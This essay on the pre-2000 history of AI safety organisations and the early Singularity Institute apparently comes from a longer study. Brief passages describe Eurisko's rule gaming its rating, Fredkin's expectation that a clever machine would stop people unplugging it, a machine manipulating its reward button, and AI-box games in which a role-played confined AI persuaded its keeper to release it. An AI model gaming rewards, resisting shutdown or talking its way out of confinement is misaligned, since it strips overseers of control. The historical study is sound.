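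In his London talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) recalled discussing AI safety around 1990 with Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write the ideas up, but Drexler did so only shortly before the talk. He called the delay "decades of procrastination on something important".

The version he finally presented treats advanced AI as a collection of services rather than one machine in charge of everything. Each service does a limited task with limited time and resources. A translation program, for instance, might draw on enormous knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, but it would only translate text. A system that plans actions could use a separate program trained to predict what people would object to. A person would still make the important decisions by choosing among several plans.

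The talk does not show how much of this dates from 1990. Drexler called it a developed version of the earlier ideas, and many of his examples come from much later AI. Still, he had an institute, some kind of technical approach, and encouragement from one of the most eminent people in AI. Frickel and Gross's theory would count all three as advantages. If he had written up the ideas and put someone to work on them, Foresight might have had a research programme on safe AI ten years before the Singularity Institute was founded.

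Drexler explained that for years "one couldn't talk about advanced AI", although one could talk about nanotechnology. But he had described how swarms of assemblers might escape and destroy the living world, which people called the "gray goo problem". According to the Foresight Institute's history, this kept many scientists from taking his proposals seriously, because they did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible.

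### The Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association

Much of the debate about superintelligence in the 1990s took place on the Extropians' mailing list, which started in 1991. Max More and Tom Bell had formed the Extropy Institute in 1990 to promote transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More recalled that he and another graduate student had started the institute with no money.

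The list brought together most of the people an alignment organisation would have wanted. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reports that hundreds of its discussions contained ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. *A double feature on the Extropians* names Drexler, Minsky and the economist Robin Hanson as members too, and reports that much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk already appears in messages from 1996.

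In September 1998 members of the Extropians email list spent two weeks arguing about Vinge's "singularity", the point at which minds greater than ours would take control of events. A selection of 15 posts from the debate survives (Extropians email list, 1998). In one of them, Hal Finney examined the popular analogy that future minds will be as far beyond us as we are beyond insects. Insects cannot understand people, so the analogy implies that people could not understand those minds. If the analogy held, it would be hard to design such a mind safely, since a designer needs at least some idea of how it will behave.

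A large gap in the early record makes it hard to trace who thought of what. *AI Risk & Opportunity* explains that subscribers to the Extropians mailing list had agreed to keep their discussions private, and that publishing the early years would require permission from everyone involved. Muehlhauser therefore set out to collect posts from 1998 onward, but Wei Dai, a former member who hosts a copy of the archive, noticed that it also contains messages from 1996 and 1997. *An interactive version of the Extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. The successor list's archive begins about a year and a half after the old one ends.

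Little of the Extropians mailing list from 1991 to 1995 is public. One exception is a report on the list's traffic that Wilson (1994) forwarded to another mailing list in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, remarking that the Extropians had gone quiet. Deku-shrub, a user of the forum LessWrong, has assembled most issues of the magazine *Extropy* from 1988 to 1996, which helps to fill the gap. Someone on the list may have worked out a good deal about AI safety before 1996 without leaving any public trace.

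The Extropy Institute, which ran the list, had other aims. In 1997 it advertised its forums as places for "limit-busting, life-extensionist, pro-technology" ideas. CGS's *Advocates for transhuman*, a profile of the movement, quotes a 1999 speech in which More said it was time to "amend the human constitution", by which he meant ending ageing and improving people's bodies and minds. When the board closed the institute in 2006, its president wrote in *Support our future* that the mission was "essentially completed", which an organisation set up to make superintelligent machines safe could hardly have claimed. She listed its goals as developing a transhumanist philosophy, encouraging debate about improving the human condition, and training activists to spread these ideas.

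In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to get transhumanism taken seriously in universities. Bostrom was already writing about superintelligence, but the association covered the whole range of technologies that might change human beings. Like the Extropy Institute, it fails both (c) and (d).

### Whether MIRI had a precedent

A group outside the English-speaking world might meet the criteria. The clearest candidate is FIfF, a West German society of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility, founded in 1984. Like CPSR, it was concerned with military computing and privacy, and it fails the same two criteria. Japan began a large national AI programme in 1982, but its purpose was to build intelligent machines.

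There is little evidence about other countries. The allied groups that Finn and DuPont name were American or British, and the chronologies of AI safety draw mostly on works in English. These sources could easily omit a committee of the Soviet Academy of Sciences or a small Japanese research group. The table covers only candidates for which there is some evidence.

| Body | (a) Lasts | (b) Own people or money | (c) Advanced AI is its main subject | (d) Aims to make the AI itself safe |
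|---|---|---|---|---|
| System safety engineering, from the 1950s | Yes | Yes | No | Ordinary machines only |
| Good's proposed association, 1970 | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Serbelloni conference, 1972 | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| CPSR, 1981–2013 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| FIfF, from 1984 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Foresight Institute, from 1986 | Yes | Yes | No, a second subject | Partly |
| Extropy Institute, 1990–2006 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
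| World Transhumanist Association, from 1998 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of these bodies meets all the criteria for an alignment organisation, so the strict claim that MIRI had no precedent holds, at least for the countries whose records historians have published in English. Dropping criterion (d), which could be criticised as favouring MIRI, would not change this result, because every lasting body in the table also fails (c).

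Dropping (c) matters more, because the Foresight Institute then has an arguable claim from 1986, fourteen years before the Singularity Institute. The claim is based on Drexler's chapter about dangers and his work on trustworthy systems. It is weak, because the institute did far more to make nanotechnology safe than to make AI safe.

The looser claim that nobody had organised around the dangers of intelligent machines before 2000 is false. CPSR, which had thousands of members, campaigned for years against AI in weapons. Under the wider definition of AI safety, which includes accidents, CPSR in the mid-1980s has a stronger case for being first than MIRI does.

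## Why AI researchers founded no such organisation

CPSR attracted thousands of members, but no AI researcher set up a comparable body to deal with machines cleverer than people. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, tried to interest his colleagues in the danger. "I can't persuade anyone else in the field to worry this way," he told Pamela McCorduck for *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of the field. He said that some colleagues agreed with him but thought that mentioning the danger would be "a great disservice to the world", while others advised him to wait until it was more obvious that such machines were coming.

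This is one man's account of private conversations, but hardly anyone else asked researchers the question so directly. At least five plausible reasons could explain why nobody joined him. A good explanation must also be consistent with the fact that three people founded an institute in 2000, even though AI was still weak.

### AI seemed too far away

People seldom devote their careers to a danger they expect to be generations away. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI and traced old predictions to their sources. He found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. Marvin Minsky, for example, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI even as a medium-term possibility. In a collection of published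 forecasts that contractors had assembled for MIRI, Muehlhauser found only three from 1971 to 1992.

The failed predictions also hurt the field's reputation. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that AI had always been on "the border of crackpottery". In *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) recalls that a committee preparing a report on computer science for the National Science Foundation planned to leave AI out, until the eminent computer scientist Donald Knuth insisted on including it. Talk of superintelligence was therefore still as risky for researchers as it had been at the time of the Lighthill report. Fredkin's colleagues may have had this risk in mind when they spoke of a disservice, although they could also have meant that he would frighten the public.

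The funding slumps explain the lack of an organisation less well than the change in expectations does. The Pentagon's research agency cut its support for AI in the early 1970s, around the time of the Lighthill report in Britain. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whose history Muehlhauser quotes, remembered roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. Between 1980 and 1988 the AI industry grew from a few million dollars to billions. If money had been the main obstacle, we would expect somebody to have founded an organisation then.

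The AI boom of the 1980s centred on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow task, which gave researchers little reason to think about superintelligence. One such program configured orders for new computers, and by 1986 it was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year. In 1984, near the height of the boom, senior researchers warned at a panel of an "AI winter". It came a few years later, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and many expert-system companies failed.

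The belief that AI was far off cannot be the whole explanation, because the optimists of the 1960s founded no organisations either. Researchers after 1973 also did not necessarily think AI was very remote. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer in Michie's 1972 poll was fifty years, compared with thirty to forty in most later surveys. The poll seems to have offered only about five options, so some people may have rounded up to fifty. Several organisations were working on AI safety by the time Grace wrote, so an estimate ten or twenty years longer hardly explains why there had been none before.

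### Believers trusted AI and critics doubted it

Few people will join an alignment organisation if most of those who think advanced AI is possible trust it and most of those who distrust it doubt that it is possible. AI researchers and their best-known critic, Joseph Weizenbaum, divided roughly this way in the quarrel over his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychotherapist. McCorduck watched a visiting Soviet computer scientist, Andrei Yershov, try it at Stanford in 1965. Yershov knew he was typing to a machine, but soon told it his worries about his wife and children. Reactions like this disturbed Weizenbaum. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes his conclusion that, since nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

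Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the book to a short argument:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot describe some parts of human experience.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

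McCarthy saw the book as an attack on science. In a draft review that March, McCarthy (1976) wrote that the book, taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology, though he doubted that Weizenbaum meant it literally. He also thought Weizenbaum denied that computers could reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that he had written nearly the opposite, and that he saw no way to limit the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He argued that a computer would learn from different experiences than people do, so its intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human matters.

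Alignment researchers today worry about something close to a machine of unlimited intelligence that is alien to human affairs. Weizenbaum had both parts of this idea, but used them to argue about which jobs computers should do. He opposed computer psychotherapy because he thought it would lead patients to see themselves as objects. He opposed speech recognition research because he expected armies to use it on the battlefield and governments to use it for eavesdropping. He wanted scientists to give up such projects, so an organisation built on his principles would have failed criterion (d).

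Two days later McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, proposed five questions for a public debate with Weizenbaum. They included whether science had become a "slow-acting poison", whether computers could ever understand people, and whether research could be obscene, which was Weizenbaum's word for projects such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer. None of the questions was about losing control of a machine, although McCarthy had four years earlier described a machine that manipulates its own designer in his letter to Michie. He was more concerned about losing control of research, because he thought that the movement to assess new technologies wanted "power of approval over scientific work" and that Weizenbaum was helping it.

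The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, came closer to the alignment problem. Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book*, expected that some complex problems would need programs that grow beyond what their authors wrote. He argued that people should not trust such a program merely because they believed they had designed it intelligently, and that only experience could validate it. This is good advice when a program's failures are harmless, but it doesn't help with the irreversible mistakes that concerned Wiener. In September, Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book reviews*, noted that people had already discussed reviews of Weizenbaum's book widely over computer networks. Researchers were clearly willing to argue about the ethics of AI, but they focused on whether to do the research and what to use it for.

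The quarrel went on for years. In 1983 Weizenbaum reviewed a book by McCorduck and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, for The New York Review of Books. Weizenbaum thought Japan's national AI project had little chance of anything like full success. McCorduck and Feigenbaum replied in a letter to the magazine that opened by calling him "the Torquemada of computing", after the Spanish inquisitor. McCarthy (1986) was still answering him in *Reply to Weizenbaum*.

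Other critics doubted AI more thoroughly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in 1965, and MIT's Papert (1968) answered in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* with what he called "A Budget of Fallacies". Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the time. Anyone Dreyfus convinced had no reason to worry about superintelligent machines.

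Critics who took AI seriously mostly worried about its present uses. Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, called for a major programme of study and urged researchers to inform the public about their work. Such a programme could well have led to an organisation, but Rosenberg focused it on employment, privacy, decision-making and social organisation, and considered only the areas of AI with an immediate effect.

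The field's leaders mostly expected good results from AI. McCorduck recalls that McCarthy liked to invent stories showing that technology was "human salvation, not human menace". Allen Newell, another of the field's founders, told her in the mid-1970s that machines would keep getting smarter until there was not much left for people to do. He spent the rest of his career on a computer model of the human mind.

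Good, Michie and Fredkin were exceptions, since they all expected AI and worried about it. Even Minsky told McCorduck in the 1970s that a certain number of people should be worrying about whether AI would be a huge disaster. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27 percent of the people in Michie's poll expected human-level machines within twenty years, and about half of those who answered the takeover question thought the risk was more than negligible. If all 67 people in the poll answered that question and the two opinions were unrelated, about nine people held both. Nine people could have started an institute, but they would have had to find one another first. After 1976, their colleagues would probably have seen any worry about AI as an attack on the field.

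### Machines as successors

Moravec is the clearest example of an AI researcher who was content for machines to replace people. In *Mind Children* (1988) he compared people to ageing parents whose children leave to seek their fortunes. He did not expect everyone to disappear, because he thought people might be able to transfer their minds into machines. Moravec also made two of the three forecasts that Muehlhauser found for the years 1971 to 1992, so a reader in the late 1980s who wanted to know when such machines would arrive was likely to find a forecast by someone who welcomed them.

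Fredkin can sound much the same. In *Turing's Prophecy*, Kurzweil (2001) quotes him as saying that people need not be the best in the universe, since a crane can already lift more than they can. McCorduck remembers him suggesting that mature AIs might keep people as pets. He thought machines with goals of their own were coming whatever anyone did. Computers were becoming so cheap that a newspaper boy would one day be able to buy a powerful enough one with a month's savings, and no government could license them all.

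Yet Fredkin still wanted researchers to develop AI in whatever way was best for society as a whole, rather than leave it to "some singular mad genius". He pointed out that McCarthy's plan to ask the machine for advice assumed that the good guys would have it first. He also expected a very clever machine to make sure nobody unplugged it, perhaps by offering people a cure for some disease.

Fredkin believed that AI was unavoidable, and for him this was a reason to look for allies. Moravec's attitude deprived a possible organisation of one eminent recruit and perhaps a few of his admirers. There is little evidence that enough AI researchers shared his attitude to explain why the others founded no organisation.

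### Nothing to publish

In 1975, a student who wanted to write a thesis on controlling superintelligent machines would have had no machine to test, no accepted measure of success and probably no supervisor. Even a researcher who feared such machines might therefore have gone back to chess or computer vision. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from how academic careers work, and Fredkin's colleagues gave him other reasons.

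Researchers also had more problems to work on than this explanation suggests. In his 1976 review, Buchanan asked how a program could give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its output, and how it could convey its limits. He thought a program was less dangerous if it could show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. This was a practical research topic, and his own group at Stanford was developing MYCIN, a medical program that could explain why it had asked a question or reached a conclusion.

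A program may explain its reasoning clearly and still pursue the wrong goal. By the early 1980s researchers had an example of that problem too. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko invented rules of thumb and rated each one by how much it had contributed to the program's discoveries. One rule quickly reached almost the highest possible rating because, as Lenat found, it added its own name to the list of contributors whenever the program made a valuable discovery. McCarthy had imagined a machine that gets its reward without doing the work, and Eurisko was a working program that did this. Lenat published the episode, but no organisation took it up. Nor did any organisation take up Weld and Etzioni's "call to arms", which appeared at a leading AI conference in 1994.

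The shortage of problems may have resulted partly from the lack of an organisation. Researchers had published several good starting points, but it was nobody's job to collect them, see that they were related and turn them into a subject that a student could choose.

### No Hiroshima and no gene splicing

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. For the next five years, much like Good later, he had a warning that few colleagues took seriously. Then scientists discovered nuclear fission, and the American bomb project brought thousands of researchers together. In June 1945 a group in Chicago under James Franck advised the government against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan, but it had to do so in secret.

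Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded their lasting organisations after Hiroshima. By the end of 1945 they had started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the body that became the Federation of American Scientists, and the following year they helped to persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control. The bomb had drawn the public's attention to them. Many of them also already worked in the same few laboratories and had argued about the bomb before anyone used it, an advantage that Good and Michie lacked.

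Biologists took precautions with spliced DNA even though the technique had not hurt anyone. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from two different viruses, and by the next year other researchers were copying spliced DNA in bacteria. Some biologists worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues publicly asked researchers to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on how most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued rules for its grantees in 1976.

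Like the Serbelloni conference, Asilomar was a single meeting that lasted a few days. But the biologists could name the experiments that worried them and stop them at once, whereas the ten men at Bellagio had no dangerous experiments to postpone. The biologists also had a powerful funder ready to enforce what they decided.

AI researchers knew about the biologists' precautions. In his April 1976 reply, McCarthy asked Weizenbaum to clarify his views on splicing DNA, and remarked that the biologists had apparently worried only about something infectious escaping from a laboratory. Buchanan criticised Weizenbaum for suggesting that scientists need not give reasons for stopping such research. Neither man proposed similar precautions for AI, presumably because no program of the time could have done much harm by escaping.

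The lack of a shock or a dangerous technique helps to explain why AI researchers did not organise in large numbers. It cannot explain why nobody founded even a small institute before 2000, because AI had still produced neither when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded that year. In the most famous event of the preceding years, an IBM computer defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, without putting anyone in danger.

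### Which causes mattered most

The table ranks the causes by how well each explains both the long absence and the founding in 2000.

| Cause | Absence before 2000 | Founding in 2000 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers trusted AI and critics doubted it | Explains much of the whole period | Fits, since the founders began as believers | Mostly documents |
| AI seemed far away | Explains the years after about 1973 | Fits, since the founders expected it sooner | Documents for the belief, mostly inference for its effect |
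| Researchers had nothing to publish | Explains academics only, and only partly | Fits, since the institute did not need academic approval | Inference |
| Some welcomed or accepted successors | Explains a few individuals | Has little bearing on it | Documents for those individuals |
| There was no shock or dangerous technique | Explains the lack of a large movement | Does not fit, since there was still neither | Inference from physics and biology |

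The split between believers and critics comes first among the explanations because it also applies to the 1960s, when researchers expected AI soon and still founded nothing. The founding of the Singularity Institute is compatible with this explanation, because its founders began as enthusiasts for smarter-than-human AI and only later made safety their purpose. Believers could change their minds in this way without any progress in AI.

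The second cause holds because expectations for AI recovered outside the field before they did inside it. Muehlhauser attributes 18 of the forecasts in MIRI's collection to a close-knit group of futurists, including Yudkowsky, who emerged in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists such as the Extropians'. Yudkowsky had no university post, so he could talk about superintelligence without worrying about his standing among AI researchers.

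## How the Singularity Institute was founded and how its aim changed

Yudkowsky was 17 when he finished the first version of *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he put online in November 1996. He began with the speed of computers, which had been doubling about every two years. If machines of human ability took over the research behind the doublings, the first doubling would still take two years, but the researchers would then think twice as fast, so the second would take one year and the third six months. The times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), after which the argument sets no limit on the speed. The argument depends on every doubling needing the same amount of work. If each needed twice as much as the last, every doubling would take two years.

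Good had described a similar chain of improvements in 1959 and called for an association in 1970, but nobody founded one. Yudkowsky had an institute within four years of his essay, more because of his circumstances than his argument.

### From a mailing list to a charity

The Extropians' mailing list gave Yudkowsky readers who already took superintelligence seriously. In spring 1999 he started a smaller list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of a mind smarter than any human. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list the new list's original parent and proposed to pool the members' "time, brains, influence, and money".

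In September 1999 Yudkowsky began asking how to start an organisation. In *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he asked who had founded the Extropy and Foresight institutes, how they had incorporated and where they had found their first funders. By October he had a name, the "Singularity Institute", which he used in a half-joking forecast, *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999). He imagined the institute asking in July 2007 to borrow the world's spare computing power for a day. It would announce that it was testing an AI, in a press release full of technobabble that avoided the word "Singularity".

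On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted a detailed plan to the mailing lists, and the institute followed in July. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (Timelines) dates the founding to 27 July and lists the founders as Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. Its source is the institute's own website, which gave 27 July as the date of incorporation. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the institute's Wikipedia entry, gives 22 July and omits Sabine Atkins. The 22nd was a Saturday, when a state office is unlikely to have registered a charity, so 27 July is the better date for the legal founding.

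Brian and Sabine Atkins provided the first money. Brian was an Internet entrepreneur who had met Yudkowsky on the Extropians' list. Yudkowsky needed to convince only one couple, whereas Michie had spent almost two years writing to the Rockefeller Foundation to arrange one five-day meeting, and afterwards could not raise £4,000. The institute needed no building because it existed mainly online, and none of its founders had a department to protect. In April 2001 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that American donors could now deduct their gifts from their taxes (Yudkowsky 2001, *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*).

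### A plan to build the machine by 2010

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, wanted to build a superintelligence before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology, which he called the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. Protecting the world from AI was not the founders' original aim. He planned to start with a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. His target date was 2010, though he preferred 2005. He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, the program in which one rule came to be credited with other rules' discoveries.

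He did not believe that any single team could afford to write a mind, so he planned to spread the work:

1. Volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone may use and improve, as they had done with the Linux operating system.
2. Businesses would use it to find bugs and write programs more cheaply. Information technology accounted for half of American capital spending, so he expected a significant saving to be enough to create an industry.
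3. The industry's improvements would flow back into the shared core.
4. A nonprofit institute would pay for the first prototype and for the final seed AI.

Yudkowsky expected the institute to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people. He hoped for "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley" and no interference from politicians. He thought his supporters should oppose any attempt by governments to regulate AI, and evade the rules if they passed. The open-source project, in his view, might have to move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

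By September 2000 he had marked large parts of the plan obsolete. He now thought a seed AI might need fewer resources, so a private team could build it without waiting for an industry. Founding the institute had made the project smaller and possibly faster, but it had not made the project safer.

While Yudkowsky was planning, Bill Joy, the much more prominent co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the opposite advice. His essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than earlier weapons because their products might copy themselves. It called for "relinquishment", meaning that researchers should give up some lines of work altogether. *Timeline of AI safety* lists Joy beside Good and Vinge as an early commentator.

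Joy and Yudkowsky agreed that nanotechnology was dangerous. Joy proposed giving up dangerous technologies, which left his readers with nothing to design, and his essay did not lead to a lasting organisation for making AI safe. Yudkowsky had a far smaller audience, but he proposed something its members could build.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In the plan, Yudkowsky wanted the seed AI to improve until "it can decide what to do next". He gave it no goal beyond that because he did not think it needed one. He explained why in a series of blog posts in 2008, in which he treated his younger self as a case study in bad reasoning. In the late 1990s he had argued roughly as follows:

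1. If some things really are right, a mind far more intelligent than ours will discover what they are.
2. A mind that knows what is right will do it.
3. If nothing is really right, it does not matter what the machine does.
4. People should therefore build a superintelligence as soon as possible.

The first step is plausible, at least for anyone who thinks moral questions have true answers. The second step fails because a machine could know what people consider right and treat it as one more fact about them, much as a chess player can know what the opponent wants without wanting it. Bostrom later called the general point the orthogonality thesis. Burden et al. describe it as a conjecture that any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, but Yudkowsky's plan depended on its being false, and he had no good evidence that it was. The third step is also weak, because people could still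 care what happened to them even if the universe did not.

His belief changed gradually. By his account, he began in 2000 to study how a designer could give an AI a morality, at first only in case intelligence did not produce one by itself. Working on the problem full time undermined his reason for thinking it unnecessary. Even so, he spent a year or two adjusting his old plan instead of admitting that it had been wrong. In the post *My Naturalistic Awakening* he described finally seeing a superintelligence as a process that steers the world towards whatever goals it has. He then realised that his original project, if it had worked, could have killed everyone. Timelines places the whole change between 2000 and 2003.

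He is honest about his mistakes in these posts, but he wrote them at least five years after the events and arranged them as a lesson in rationality. Documents from the time support the main outline of his account. His plan of January 2000 left the machine to determine its own goals, and by the following spring he was circulating drafts of a book-length work on how to design those goals.

The change affects when the institute counts as having become an alignment organisation. From July 2000 it was a lasting organisation with its own people and money, and advanced AI was its only subject. It is less clear whether it aimed from the start to make the AI itself safe. Its tax return for 2000 gives its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", but a charity files its return after the year has ended, and by then Yudkowsky was well into his work on Friendliness. On a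 strict reading, the institute met criterion (d) only in 2001, which is still earlier than any known rival.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

The institute released the finished version of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* in June 2001. In it, Yudkowsky (2001) ruled out any method that relied on the AI staying unintelligent or believing something false, because such a method would eventually fail. He also thought designers should assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

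The following year Yudkowsky tested part of this assumption in a game. He played a confined AI, a volunteer played its keeper, and they talked by text. Timelines records games in March and July 2002 and August 2005, and each time the keeper let the AI out. Vinge had predicted that a prisoner could talk its way free, and Yudkowsky did so without being superintelligent. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell how he won. In 2008 he wrote that he had played five games in all and lost two.

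If force will not work, the AI has to want the right things. Yudkowsky knew that no programmer could list them all. He illustrated the alternative with an imaginary country where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want the right and the Sinisters want the left, but both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would need only this shared aim and could find out for itself which side was safer.

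An AI might still have the wrong aim because its programmers had misunderstood or misstated what they wanted. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to treat its goals as a best guess about what they should be, and the programmers' words as evidence. Burden et al. summarise the design as an AI whose main goal is to become more Friendly and which refines its idea of Friendliness from experience.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose the AI gives a 50 percent probability to its programmers wanting people to run their own lives, and 50 percent to their wanting people merely to feel content. A programmer then tells it never to drug people into contentment. The AI estimates a 90 percent chance of hearing this if the first possibility is true, and a 10 percent chance if the second is. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, it now gives the first possibility 90 percent. A second, independent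 remark of the same kind would raise this to about 99 percent. Such an AI has a reason to accept corrections because each one tells it more about its goal, whereas an AI with a fixed goal would see the same correction as an obstacle.

This improves on the Three Laws, which give a robot no way to recognise a mistake in their wording. It is also more ambitious than Weld and Etzioni's planner, which protects only what somebody has listed. But the AI still needs a rule for what counts as evidence. If it believes whatever its programmers say, it could raise its confidence by controlling what they say, like McCarthy's machine that manages the man with the reward button. Yudkowsky answered that the AI should consider why a programmer had said something and discount a typing error or a lie. Someone must still define which causes of a statement are legitimate.

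Yudkowsky also answered a familiar objection from sceptics, who imagined an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the whole solar system into computers to do it. He pointed out that the story works only because everyone who hears it knows that this is unfriendly. People therefore already have the knowledge the AI lacks, and an AI that fully understood it might need no crude safety rules. This argument has the same weakness as his older one, because an AI could understand a human judgment and still not act on it.

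The book's policy chapter marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign, and selective support for particular projects with a plus. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, Yudkowsky still wrote that the institute's long-term purpose was to build the first superhuman AI itself. He had added a safety problem to the project without slowing it down. Burden et al. report that he now considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

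### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

By 2004 Yudkowsky thought the design needed a better answer to whose wishes the AI should follow. If it learned its goals from a few programmers, they would in effect choose humanity's future, and everyone else would have good reason to fight them for control of the AI. He proposed that the AI should instead base its goals on the wishes of humanity as a whole. He first called the idea "Collective Volition" and later "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", or CEV.

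"Volition" is what someone would choose with better information. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so his volition is for box B even though his decision is for box A. Burden et al. quote the definition, which begins with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and also includes what we would want if we were more like the people we wish to be and had grown up further together. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes would therefore not count as simply wanting a cigarette.

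The AI would make this prediction for everyone and act only where the results agreed. If it predicted that 95 percent of people would want to end a disease and that nobody would mind much, it should help. If it predicted that 60 percent would want a single world religion and the other 40 percent would strongly object, it should not act. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for a minority to block an action than for a majority to demand one.

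CEV handles two problems that *Creating Friendly AI* had left open. Rival groups could all accept the same rule, because none of them would be writing its own values into the machine. The rule also allows for moral progress. If the citizens of ancient Athens had built an AI to enforce their actual opinions, it would have preserved slavery, whereas an AI following CEV would have acted on what they would have thought after learning and reflecting more.

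CEV faces strong objections. People's wishes might not converge however much they learned, and Burden et al. ask how much agreement would be enough. The AI would have to predict the considered opinions of billions of people, most of whom have never thought about the questions. Most importantly, CEV describes a goal without explaining how to make a machine pursue it. This is a limit of the proposal more than a mistake, because Yudkowsky intended CEV as a design philosophy.

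He joked at the start of the essay that it "should not become dreadfully obsolete until late June". He came to regard it as out of date almost at once, because it confused a starting rule for an AI with a description of a pleasant world. He kept the idea as a possible aim for a distant future but dropped it as a plan. In later writing he advised the builders of the first powerful AI to give it a limited task, since they would get only one attempt and CEV was much too complicated for that. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* calls aiming directly at CEV unworkable.

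### Money, staff and a theft

For its first few years the institute was little more than Yudkowsky and some volunteers. In July 2001 it launched Flare, a programming language for writing a seed AI, but soon shelved the project. According to Yudkowsky, the staff concluded that inventing a language only showed how little they understood the theory. The institute hired its second full-time employee, Emerson, in March 2004 and moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley in February 2005.

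The Singularity Institute had little money in its early years. Brandon Reinhart, a potential donor with no connection to the institute, examined its tax returns for *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) and found that it held about $32,450 at the end of 2004. Until 2005, it paid Yudkowsky through research grants instead of a salary.

Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, matched other people's gifts to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000, and they gave the full amount. The resulting $200,000 was about six times what the institute had held a year before the appeal. In 2007 Thiel and two other donors gave $323,000 between them. Reinhart had expected a broad base of small donors and was surprised that a few large ones provided most of the money. Yudkowsky had predicted this in his plan, noting that even charities that ask for small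 gifts typically get 80 percent of their funds from a few big donors.

In November 2009 Amy Willey Labenz, an intern, discovered that someone had been stealing from the institute, which later hired her to oversee its compliance. Two former employees had taken $118,803, and court judgments eventually required them to repay it. Muehlhauser, who became executive director in 2011, blamed the loss on poor monitoring of funds.

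Salaries were still modest when GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, interviewed the staff that February. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000. Some people on the institute's fellowship programme received only room and board. In May 2012 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained why it would not recommend the institute. He doubted its record and thought it had neglected a safer kind of AI, one that gives advice but does not act on its own.

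The figures in the table come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a digest of the tax returns since 2010.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2013 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 2017 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 29.6 |
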